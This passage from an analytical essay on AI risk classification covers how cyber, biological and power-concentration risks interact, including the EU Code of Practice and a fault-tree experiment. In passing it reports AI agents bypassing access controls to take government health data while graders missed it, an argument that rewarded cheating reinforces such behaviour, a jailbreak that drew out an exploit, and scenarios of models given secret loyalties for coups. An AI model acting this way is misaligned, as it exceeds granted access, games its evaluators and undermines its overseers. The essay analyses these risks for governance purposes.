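The risks may also have interacted in another way, with poor monitoring helping to cause the Medicare breach as well as delaying its discovery. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, describes a separately reported case, also from June, in which an OpenAI agent bypassed access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from an unnamed government website. The automated grader that scored the agent's work didn't consistently flag this. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, writing about a July hack of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested that graders had rewarded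 cheating in earlier training runs. When a grader misses the cheating, he argued, the agent still gets its reward and becomes more likely to cheat again. Nobody has shown that this happened before the Medicare breach.

This doesn't mean that a taxonomy led anyone at OpenAI to make a mistake. According to Forlini, the company responded to the hospital data case and others by blocking live internet access during training and evaluation, improving its grading and extending its monitoring. Those measures address several steps in the chain, and OpenAI's engineers didn't need a taxonomy that shows links between risks to think of them.

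### Whether several labels would be enough

Giving the Medicare breach all five labels would repair the first kind of loss but not the second, because the labels wouldn't show how they were linked. Five labels make ten pairs, and each pair could have no link, a link in either direction, or links in both. That allows 4¹⁰ patterns, or about a million. Nearly all of them are implausible, but at least two aren't: poor monitoring may have only delayed the discovery of the breach, or it may also have helped to cause it. OpenAI would want to know which was true, because better grading would have made the breach less likely only in the second case.

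Labeling many incidents can suggest that two risks are connected, but it doesn't show how. Suppose coders label 100 incidents and mark 20 as cyberattacks, 40 as governance failures and 16 as both. If the two were unrelated, we would expect about 8 incidents with both labels, so the 16 suggest a connection. But the counts would be the same whether weak governance leads to cyberattacks, cyberattacks expose weak governance, or companies in a hurry neglect both security and governance. In this example, 80% of the cyberattacks involved governance failures and 40% of the governance failures involved cyberattacks, but neither percentage measures how much one causes the other. Lawrence and colleagues made the same complaint about the World Economic Forum's maps of global risks.

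Adding dates would usually show the order of events, but not whether one caused another. The agent failed at one health body before it broke into the portal of another, but it might have tried the portal even if it had succeeded at the first. Measuring the strength of a link requires comparing what happens with and without the suspected cause. For the Medicare case, OpenAI could give the same research task to agents with and without the usual safeguards, on a sealed copy of the portal, and count the break-ins.

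Multiple labels are still worth having. They take little effort to add, and researchers can use them to find pairs of risks to investigate. Anyone who wants the whole story of an incident can also read a timeline like Information Age's. But someone who has only the labels, for example in a database that summarizes thousands of incidents, can't get the whole story from them.

### When "structural" becomes a category

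Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered structure as a perspective to use alongside accident and misuse. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) listed accident, misuse and structural risks side by side. A coder who has to choose between "accident" and "structural" for the Uber crash will again lose information, because the crash was both.

The new category is also hard to define. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out that its boundaries would be vague if it were reserved for risks where structural causes are especially important. If it instead covers every risk with a structural cause, then on Kilian's view it includes most AI risks and hardly helps to distinguish them. Kilian divides structural risks into those that start with social structures, those that start with AI systems, and feedback loops, but admits that this is something of a "chicken-and-egg problem".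 For example, a race between companies can lead one of them to release a model early, which makes the others hurry. An analyst could say this starts with the race or with the model, depending on which event they consider first.

The word "structural" can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah notes that people call the 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organization was in the wrong. Calling the Uber crash structural, for example, could draw attention to the pressure on the engineers and away from their decision to switch off the brake.

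"Accumulative" has also become a category label. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides AI risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. The systemic category includes a subheading for accumulative risks, which covers the erosion of shared knowledge, concentration of power, mass unemployment, the locking-in of present values, and human dependence on AI. The paper lists cyberattacks and biological weapons under misuse. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, cyberattacks and new pathogens are among the harms that accumulate, so someone who relied on this subheading would leave them out. Grey and Segerie do say that their categories overlap and amplify each other, and they discuss race dynamics separately as an amplifier of every category.

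The word "systemic" also has several meanings. In finance, it refers to failure spreading through a connected system. In the EU AI Act, it refers to large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Grey and Segerie use it for harms that emerge as AI becomes part of society and that no single actor intended. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* starts from the financial meaning but applies the word to large-scale harm that emerges when AI agents interact. Anyone who pools findings on "systemic risk" from all four puts different kinds of risk in one category.

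Critics can avoid most of these problems by asking whether structure contributed to each entry on the list. An investigator could then keep the Uber crash under "accident" and add that competition had made the engineers more willing to switch off the brake.

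## How cyber capability, biological risk and concentrated power affect one another

The case for assessing risks separately depends on the links between them being weak and slow. Only evidence can show whether this is true of cyber capability, biological risk and concentrated power.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) grew out of workshops with more than 300 people and concludes that AI risk "does not sit within any single domain or threat actor". It describes risk as the product of threat (who could do harm), vulnerability (what weakness they could exploit) and consequence (how bad the result would be). AI may raise all three at once. If it raised each by 20%, the risk would rise by about 73% (1.2³ ≈ 1.73), and someone who looked only at the threat would miss most of the increase.

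The formula describes one risk at a time, but it also helps describe how two risks are linked, because one risk can change the threat, the vulnerability or the consequence in another. For example, a cyberattack on hospitals during an epidemic makes the epidemic's consequences worse, though it doesn't make the epidemic more likely.

Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) also write in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* that AI risks can "accumulate, interact and amplify one another". This claim is too broad to check, so each interaction needs its own evidence.

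### General capability as a common cause

Making a model better at reasoning and coding may make it better at both hacking and biology. General capability would then be a common cause of cyber and biological risk.

*Claude Mythos 5.2*, from the American AI developer Anthropic, contains some evidence for this. Anthropic tested three recent models, without the safeguards that general users get, on cybersecurity and on designing proteins that bind to a target.

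| Model | Cybersecurity scenarios | Rediscovering known software flaws | Protein design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 61.7% | 78.3% | 79.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 67.6% | 81.3% | 82.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 76.3% | 89.6% | 85.1% |

All three tests rank the models in the same order. This is weak evidence by itself, because three models can be ranked in only six ways, so an unrelated test would match by chance one time in six. Skill at protein design is also mainly useful for making medicines, and a model that has it may be of little use to someone who wants a weapon.

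The evidence on biological weapons is more worrying but less clear. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that a model would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The tests did not establish that the models would provide such help. For cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues could cite real operations in which criminals and state-linked groups had used AI.

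Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, provides better evidence on how skills spread from one field to another. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model, which means it published the weights, the files anyone needs to run or modify the model. According to the company's account, summarized by Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as Moonshot extended the later stages of training. The company traced this to security material scattered through its general training data and to security exercises among its practice tasks. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

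Moonshot then compared the models on its own test of exploiting real flaws. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% of the tasks. A version of K3.1 Pro with the security material left in solved 90.5%, and the released version solved 81%. The released version therefore kept about five-sixths of the gain over K3 (47.7 of 57.2 points). Some of this may come from security material that Moonshot missed, but most of it probably comes from the model's skill at coding.

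Kimi K3 itself is the best counter-evidence. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American government institutes that test AI models tested K3 on 41 flaws in a browser component. K3 never managed the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker take over the target, while the most capable models managed it on an average of 20 flaws. Yet K3 scored well on general tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers an explanation. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of "distilling" Anthropic's Fable model, or training K3 on its answers. Anthropic blocks advanced questions about hacking, so those answers would have contained plenty of general skill but little about exploits.

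A model's general ability and hacking ability can therefore differ, but in this case the gap didn't last long. K3 came out in July 2026 and K3.1 Pro three months later. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the newer model matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks, although neither could complete the hardest one.

Moonshot AI's comparison covers only hacking. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes "consistent gains in every domain" from training on hundreds of domains together, but those domains are mostly coding, finance and other office work. It is plausible that general capability raises biological risk in the same way, though the case for this is much less direct.

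This link is the least difficult one for defenders of separate assessment, because specialists can account for it by giving a separate answer for each level of capability. Bayesian networks extend this method to more variables.

### Security failures that expose models, data and laboratories

A cyberattack could raise biological risk directly by exposing something its owner had withheld. The most valuable target may be the weights of a restricted model. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms, Claude Fable for general users and Claude Mythos for organizations it has approved. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) explains that Fable's safeguards include classifiers, small separate AI systems that spot harmful requests and block them. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without its classifiers and use its skills in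 both hacking and biology. Because one security failure would remove the protections in both areas, a biosecurity team has a reason to care about Anthropic's computer security even if it has no interest in cyberattacks.

The closest thing to a real case is Moonshot's alleged distillation of Fable, which didn't require a break-in. If The Decoder's explanation is right, the case also shows a limit to the link, because Moonshot would have copied the model's general skill without the material that Anthropic was blocking. Stealing the weights would have included that material.

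An attacker could also steal sensitive research data or break into a laboratory's systems. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal got non-public data from a health agency, but that case did not involve pathogens or a laboratory. Stolen information alone would leave the thief far from having a weapon, because biological work also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. Security failures are therefore probably most useful to people who already have those things and lack some piece of knowledge.

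Cyberattacks can also worsen an outbreak that has already begun. In March 2020, as Covid-19 was spreading in the Czech Republic, a cyberattack forced Brno University Hospital, which was also a testing centre for the virus, to shut down its computer network and postpone surgery. The attack did not involve AI and the disruption was local, but it is a documented case of one risk making the other more severe. It happened within hours, which is too fast for health planners to assume that cyber defences will stay the same.

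A pandemic can also add to cyber risk. When governments sent office workers home in 2020, criminals wrote scams about COVID-19 and attacked the systems that staff used to connect from home. The pandemic mostly gave them new ways to commit familiar crimes.

Cyber capability can also lower biological risk. Hospitals and laboratories that use AI to find and fix their own security flaws become harder to break into. Better AI hacking tools could therefore make laboratories more or less safe overall, depending on whether attackers or defenders benefit more from them. Counting cyber capability simply as a hazard assumes that attackers benefit more.

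### Limits on access: Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Keeping a dangerous capability away from most people should reduce the risk of misuse, but it also increases the risk of concentrated power because fewer people have a powerful tool.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives a current example. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organizations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes.

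This split leaves general users with nearly all of the model's capability. On one test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The gap reflects tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. A developer can therefore restrict a few uses without withholding the rest, so the trade-off is milder than choosing between releasing a model and keeping it secret. The safeguards can still inconvenience harmless users. When Anthropic tightened the classifiers on an earlier version in June, it admitted that they would also flag more innocent requests during routine coding.

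Under this arrangement, Anthropic decides which organizations qualify, and by default it keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. A hospital abroad that wants the best available tool for defending its network has to satisfy an American company. However, Anthropic has extended Project Glasswing, its programme for giving defenders early access, to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries.

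Limits on access to a whole model may also not last long. Anthropic at first let only a handful of organizations use a Mythos-class model, but according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it released a public version less than three months later. That version had safeguards against hacking infrastructure and sensitive questions about biology, so the release gave general users the model's ordinary abilities without changing who controlled the dangerous ones.

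None of this measures how much misuse the limits prevented, which would require comparing attacks with and without them. Vetting also does little to stop misuse by people who pass it. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US army biodefence laboratory sent the 2001 anthrax letters, and such a scientist would probably have qualified for a programme like Anthropic's.

### Publishing the weights: Kimi K3.1 Pro

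Moonshot tried to reduce misuse of K3.1 Pro by curbing its hacking ability, and in November 2026 it published the model's weights for anyone to use. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company said it didn't want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot also argued that open models help more organizations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

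Removing the security material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But a model that solves 81% of such tasks is still a capable attacker, and once people have downloaded it, Moonshot can't recall it, monitor how they use it or update its safeguards. Someone with enough computing power could also train the missing skill back in.

The release of K3.1 Pro gave something new to attackers who want to work through a whole network. AISI found it to be the first open-weight model at the level of Mythos 5 on the institute's new simulated networks. Moonshot can argue that the extra risk is small because others already offer as much. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test, more than K3.1 Pro. But that test involves writing a single exploit, which is a shorter job than working through a network, so AISI's results weaken Moonshot's argument.

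Publishing the weights spreads control over the model, since no company can switch it off or choose its users, but the hardware needed to run it limits this effect. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of it. Even at half a byte per parameter, the files would take up 1.4 terabytes, many times the memory of a personal computer. Most people will have to rent machines or use someone else's service, so firms that own large numbers of chips keep much of their advantage.

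Moonshot's experience shows that a developer can give up control of a model while removing part of a dangerous skill. It also gives a rough idea of what the removal achieves. It doesn't show that attackers have used K3.1 Pro, that defenders have gained from it, or that the same method would work for biology.

K3.1 Pro also affects how much Anthropic's limits can achieve. Mythos 5 came out in June 2026 and the weights of a comparable open model in November, so restricting Mythos 5 delayed general access to that level of hacking ability by about five months. In July, AISI had estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten through most of 2025. A five-month delay helps defenders if they use it to fix flaws, but one company's limits won't permanently prevent misuse unless others adopt them too.

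Governments can impose such limits. Baptista reports that a week before Moonshot's announcement, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws. These restrictions would slow the spread of the capability and give the Chinese state more control over who has it.

### Single points of failure and fewer sites to secure

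Concentration of power can both help and harm security. It helps by reducing the number of sites to secure, since a thief needs to succeed at only one. Suppose each company holding a dangerous model has a 5% chance a year of having its weights stolen. With one such company, the chance of a theft that year is 5%. With ten, if the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

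Shutdowns, by contrast, can do less harm when people have several companies to switch between. If each company has a 5% chance a year of a long shutdown, people who depend on one company have a 5% chance a year of losing access. People who can switch between ten companies lose access only if all ten are shut down at the same time. This is nearly impossible if the companies are independent, but not if they all rely on the same supplier, as banks sometimes do.

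Something like this shutdown happened in June 2026. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that got past the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5, and had used it to get the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, provide an exploit. Two days after the model's general release, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to suspend both worldwide. Cybersecurity experts soon urged the government to lift the ban. The ban lasted 19 days, though the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 earlier to some American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

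One government decision about one company thus took a tool away from attackers and defenders everywhere. The loss was only partial, because users could turn to other models, including Anthropic's older ones. Cyber risk also affected the concentration of power. Concern about misuse led a government to decide who could use a model, and the organizations it let back in first were all in its own country. According to Poireault, Anthropic said the jailbreak hadn't exposed any abilities unique to Mythos, so the government used considerable power in response to a fairly modest danger.

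The argument for fewer sites also has weaknesses. If one company holds the only copy of something valuable, every thief will concentrate on that company, and its risk may rise well above 5%, though it can also afford better guards. Nobody has measured which effect is larger for AI developers. The benefit of having fewer sites also mostly disappears once another developer publishes the weights of a comparable model, because then nobody has to steal anything.

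### Cyber capability as a means of seizing or keeping power

Anyone who has tried to seize a country by force has needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and coups often fail because too many of them refuse. Tom Davidson and colleagues argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of those soldiers and officials.

They describe several ways this could happen. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone inside a developer could give a model a secret loyalty that remains after the army or the government adopts it. Or a small group could have sole access to AI systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, weapons design and cyber-offence.

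Cyber capability could help someone seize power in more than one way. A group with the best hackers could disable or take over the networks its opponents depend on, and it would gain more by doing so the more their armies relied on automated weapons. A hacker could also tamper with a model during training to give it a secret loyalty, so poor security at an AI company could endanger the state.

Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, so the argument rests on forecasts about what AI will be able to do. The strongest evidence against one group having sole access is how closely developers follow one another. If a Chinese company can publish a model that matches an American one from five months earlier, a would-be dictator at either company has rivals with nearly the same tools. Davidson and colleagues respond that AI may come to speed up AI research itself, which could make a lead of a few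 months matter much more than it does today. A separate objection is that breaking into a network doesn't give anyone physical control of a capital city while most soldiers are human.

The evidence on keeping power is better. For years, governments have used commercial spyware on the phones of journalists and opposition politicians. This cyber capability helps people in office against those who might remove them, although it hasn't always prevented them from losing elections. AI could make such surveillance cheaper by reducing the number of people needed to read what the spyware collects.

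Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share powerful capabilities with several independent groups so that none has them to itself. This conflicts with restricting access, because sharing a capability more widely makes a coup harder but gives thieves and malicious insiders more opportunities. Sharing with a limited number of vetted groups is a compromise, which Anthropic's verification programmes somewhat resemble. But customers in those programmes use the model on Anthropic's terms. Anyone checking a model for secret loyalties would need deeper access, and probably some independence from the company that trained it.

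### The vulnerable world argument

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a sharp conflict between preventing mass harm and limiting power. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been good for humanity or a mixture of good and bad. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. For example, Bostrom imagines that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make from common materials, and he thinks advances in biotechnology might produce something comparable.

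He argues that a black ball would make devastation extremely likely as long as three features of the present world persist. Governments can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what most people strongly disapprove of. States can't reliably solve their worst cooperation problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would cause mass destruction if they could.

An example with invented numbers shows how demanding this is. If one person in a million wanted to use such a weapon, a world of eight billion people would contain 8,000 such people. Police who stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight. Ordinary policing stops a far smaller share, and even 99.9% would be too low if one attack were enough to end civilization.

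Bostrom doubts that halting the dangerous research or changing what people want would be enough. He claims that if the urn does contain a black ball, a world without extremely effective policing and stronger global governance won't survive it. To show what the policing might take, he describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones and AI helps to monitor the recordings. He doesn't recommend building it now, and he acknowledges that such a system could help a despotic regime to entrench itself.

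On this view, biological risk and concentrated power are linked because someone needs more power to prevent a catastrophe when fewer people are needed to cause one.

A leading reply starts from what Bostrom concedes. The economist Bryan Caplan had argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a world government could itself be a catastrophe, because a totalitarian state with no rivals might last indefinitely. Suppose the chance of a black-ball catastrophe this century is 10%, and total surveillance would cut it to 1%. If surveillance also brought a 10% chance of permanent tyranny, the chance of either disaster would be about 11%, slightly worse than without surveillance. If the chance of tyranny were 2%, the total would be about 3%, and surveillance would look worthwhile, at least to someone who cares only about these two outcomes. Nobody knows the real chance of either disaster. But someone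 who assesses biological risk alone would count the fall from 10% to 1% and miss the added risk of tyranny.

Another reply is that people can often defend themselves without giving anyone that much power. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues for speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines and more secure software. These reduce the harm an attacker can do and don't require an authority that watches everyone. The Federation of American Scientists recommends both delaying or restricting capabilities that favour attackers and using AI more for defence. But somebody has to enforce restrictions, and the Federation itself lists concentration of power among the main risks if AI becomes highly autonomous.

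Better defences are probably the most attractive option where they exist, because they lower one risk without raising the other. Bostrom's argument is about technologies that have no such defences. No discovery so far has been a black ball in his sense, so the strongest version of this link is still hypothetical.

Milder versions of this have happened. In March 2020, Hungary's parliament responded to Covid-19 by letting the government rule by decree without a time limit. The controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 were also a response to feared harm. In both cases the government gave up the power within months, although Hungary replaced its emergency law with new powers that critics thought nearly as broad.

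### How well supported each link is

In the table, "observed" means that the link has operated in at least one documented case, with or without AI. One case isn't enough to establish how often a link operates, so an observed link isn't necessarily strong. "Indirect" means that evidence supports part of the mechanism, and "argued only" means that reasoning alone supports the link.

| Link | Effect | Best evidence | Strongest counter-evidence | Status |
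|---|---|---|---|---|
| General capability → cyber and biological risk | Raises both | Cyber and protein-design scores rise together; Kimi K3.1 Pro kept five-sixths of its gain in hacking | Kimi K3 was strong in general and weak at exploits; protein design isn't weapon-making | Indirect |
| Theft of models, data or laboratory secrets → biological risk | Raises | An AI agent took non-public data from a health agency | The data had nothing to do with pathogens; weapons take practical skill | Indirect |
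| Cyberattack → severity of an outbreak | Raises | Brno University Hospital, 2020 | Local and brief | Observed |
| Outbreak → cyberattacks | Raises | Scams and attacks on remote working, 2020 | Mostly familiar crimes | Observed |
| AI for cyber defence → biological risk | Lowers | Laboratories and hospitals can find their own flaws | Attackers can use the same tools | Argued only |
| Limits on access → cyber and biological misuse | Lowers | Safeguards block harmful requests; Kimi K3 may have missed what Anthropic blocked | A comparable open model followed in five months; insiders can pass vetting | Indirect |
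| Limits on access → concentration of power | Raises | Anthropic and the US government chose who could use Mythos | Anthropic has widened access; rivals catch up | Observed for control of access, argued only for wider power |
| Concentration → loss of service | Raises | 19-day suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Users had other models | Observed |
| Concentration → theft of dangerous models | Lowers | Fewer sites to secure | A single site attracts more attackers; open weights need no theft | Argued only |
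| Cyber capability → seizing power | Raises | Davidson and colleagues' account of coups | No known case; rivals are close behind | Argued only |
| Cyber capability → keeping power | Raises | Governments' use of spyware on opponents | Some lost office anyway | Observed |
| Fear of cyber or biological harm → concentration of power | Raises | Export controls in 2026; rule by decree in Hungary, 2020 | Governments gave up these particular powers within months | Observed |
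| A technology that lets a few people cause mass destruction → need for extreme central power | Raises | Bostrom's vulnerable world argument | Better defences may be enough; no such technology has appeared | Argued only |

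## Whether categories change what people assess

Several of the links in the table above have occurred in real cases, but most AI risk taxonomies have no place to record them. This omission may not matter much, because someone using a list of separate risks can still think about how they affect each other. Critics make the stronger claim that people who use a list come to neglect whatever is missing from it.

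### The fault-tree experiment

The best-known evidence for this claim comes from an experiment about cars that won't start, which the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1978. According to *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), the experiment used a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. The tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh for all other problems.

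One group of college students saw the full tree, and two smaller groups saw trees with three of the main branches removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch shown. Students who noticed that branches were missing should have added those branches' share to "all other problems".

| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | Starting, ignition and mischief removed (29 students) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26 students) |
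|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| What "all other problems" should have been | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

The group in the third column moved only about a sixth of the missing share into "all other problems", and the group in the last column moved a little over a quarter. Both groups assigned the rest to the branches they could still see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43%.

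The students made this mistake even though the instructions told them that the named categories probably didn't cover everything. Many taxonomists include a similar warning, and this result suggests such warnings may not help much.

In the first study, the shares had to add up to 100, so anyone who put too little under "other" had to put too much somewhere else. A second study found the same pattern and also asked how likely a starting failure was overall. People who saw a shortened tree thought a failure was less likely, so the missing branches lowered their estimate of the total risk as well as changing how they divided it.

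Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did somewhat better. The 16 who saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches put 21.5% under "other", but the answers of 13 mechanics who saw the full tree implied 44.1%. The mechanics thus gave "other" about half of its due, while students with the same branches missing gave it 30% of its due. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics "almost as insensitive" as lay people, which seems slightly harsh, though the groups were small. A later replication, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

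The "correct" figures in these studies are other people's estimates, not records of actual breakdowns. People usually judge an event more likely when someone spells out the ways it could happen, so those who saw the full tree may have overestimated some causes. The experiment shows that the list changed people's answers, but not which answers were most accurate.

### Why people underestimate what is missing

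*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) distinguishes three possible explanations: availability, ambiguity and credibility. Each would have different consequences for AI risk taxonomies.

People may not think of the missing causes because nothing reminds them (availability), in which case a prompt might be enough. They may be unsure where a branch ends and count a missing cause under one they can see (ambiguity), in which case clearer definitions would help. Or they may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). An official taxonomy might then mislead people more than an amateur one, because they trust it more.

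Prompts can also backfire. In one experiment in the 2000 paper, people who had to think of more reasons for a failure gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who had to think of fewer. They found the longer task harder and seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that such problems were rare. People with more knowledge relied on the evidence they recalled rather than how easily it came to mind. If the same thing happens with AI risks, it would be safer to ask specialists, because asking a non-specialist for ten ways a cyberattack could worsen an epidemic might make the link seem less likely than asking for two.

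### From missing causes to missing links

The fault-tree result applies fairly well to whole risks missing from a list. The average AI risk framework leaves out most kinds of risk, and people who use one to plan will probably underestimate the risks it omits.

The experiment's result applies less well to missing links between risks. Participants didn't have to say whether a weak battery makes other faults more likely, so the researchers wouldn't have noticed if students with the full tree had ignored every interaction between its branches. The experiment tested whether people remember causes that are missing from a diagram, while critics of AI taxonomies mostly worry about links between risks that the taxonomies already list.

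The students also had a box for whatever the tree omitted, and they put too little in it. Someone who scores 24 AI risks separately usually has no such box for the links between them. This could make the neglect worse, but we can't tell from the experiment by how much.

Slovic and colleagues do give examples of experts who overlooked interactions:

- At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables for separate safety systems ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems.
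- Designers of the DC-10 airliner hadn't realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems.
- Dams and levees made floods rarer but encouraged people to build on flood plains, so the average yearly loss went up.

These correspond quite closely to a common cause, a cascade and a risk trade-off. But Slovic and colleagues picked them to illustrate mistakes, and nobody has shown that a list of separate hazards led the engineers to make those mistakes. Engineers may overlook interactions simply because they are hard to see.

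### The EU Code of Practice

A company that has promised to follow a list is less free to ignore it than a student in an experiment. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that AI developers can use to comply with the EU AI Act. It applies only to the most advanced general-purpose models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies. "Systemic risk" here has the Act's meaning, not the financial one.

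Every company that signs has to assess four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

A company also has to look for other systemic risks. An appendix gives examples to draw on, including concentration of power and risks to privacy, the environment and economic security. A company therefore has to consider concentration of power but, unlike with cyber offence, can decide that it doesn't qualify as a systemic risk of its model.

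While compiling its list, the company also looks at the nature of each candidate risk. One of six "contributing characteristics" is "compounding or cascading", which means that the risk can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions. The company therefore considers interactions when deciding which risks to assess, but the later steps mostly treat each risk separately.

| Measure | What the company does | Must it assess combined risk? |
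|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Identifies systemic risks, partly by looking at characteristics such as cascading | No, though it may notice links |
| 2.2 | Develops scenarios for each identified risk | No |
| 3.3 | Models how each risk could come about | No |
| 3.4 | Estimates the probability and severity of harm from each risk | No |
| 4.1 | Decides whether each risk and "the overall systemic risk" are acceptable | Yes, but by a method of its own choosing |

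A company could include links between risks at any of these steps. Under Measure 3.3, for example, its model of biological risk could begin with someone stealing the AI model's weights. But a company that treats each risk in isolation would still satisfy the first four measures as written.

Measure 4.1 is harder to satisfy in this way, because the company has to explain why its criteria keep the overall risk acceptable. The overall risk can be unacceptable even when each separate risk is acceptable, so the simplest rule, checking each risk against its own limit, may not be enough. Suppose a company sets a limit of 2% a year for each of the four specified risks and its model is exactly at the limit on all of them. The chance of at least one disaster in a year could then be anywhere from 2%, if the disasters always happen together, to 8%, if no two ever happen in the same year. A company that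 would accept 2% but not 8% couldn't tell from the separate results whether the overall risk was acceptable. The estimates may not even be numbers, since Measure 3.4 allows scores such as "moderate" or "critical", and there is no obvious way to combine two "moderate" scores.

The drafters did address one link directly. Commitment 6 requires companies to protect their models well enough to keep the systemic risks from theft acceptable, and this covers biological risk as much as cyber risk. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights are already public, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. So the drafters could still see that poor security affects several risks, even though they organized the document around separate ones.

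Trade-offs between risks also get some attention. A company that finds a risk unacceptable has to add safeguards and then repeat the assessment from the identification stage. If it limits access to a model to reduce hacking, the second assessment could reveal that the limit has concentrated power. The company will notice this only if someone thinks of concentration of power when listing risks, so the choice of categories does matter here.

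It's unclear why concentration of power isn't one of the specified risks. The drafters had to work within the Act, which limits systemic risks to those specific to the most advanced capabilities. Concentration of power depends heavily on who owns and controls a model, so it may fit that definition less easily than cyber offence does. The chairs say in general terms that they faced "challenging legal constraints", and the omission may be due more to the law than to a failure to think about power.

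### Company safety frameworks

The Code requires companies to write a frontier safety framework, a document on how they assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

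Most of the companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. Stelling and colleagues say that the frameworks concentrate on predefined categories, such as CBRN and cyber offence, and lack a process for detecting new threats. This looks a lot like the fault-tree result, in that companies seem to settle on a short list of risks and not look beyond it.

But the comparison doesn't show that the categories caused the neglect. For that, Stelling and colleagues would have needed similar companies that worked without predefined categories. Companies may also write narrow frameworks because they have too few staff, or because they don't want to make promises they might break. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. So a company's lawyers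 may well object to a vague promise to "assess interactions between risks", even if its safety team supports it.

A better search for new risks wouldn't necessarily reveal how two known risks affect each other.

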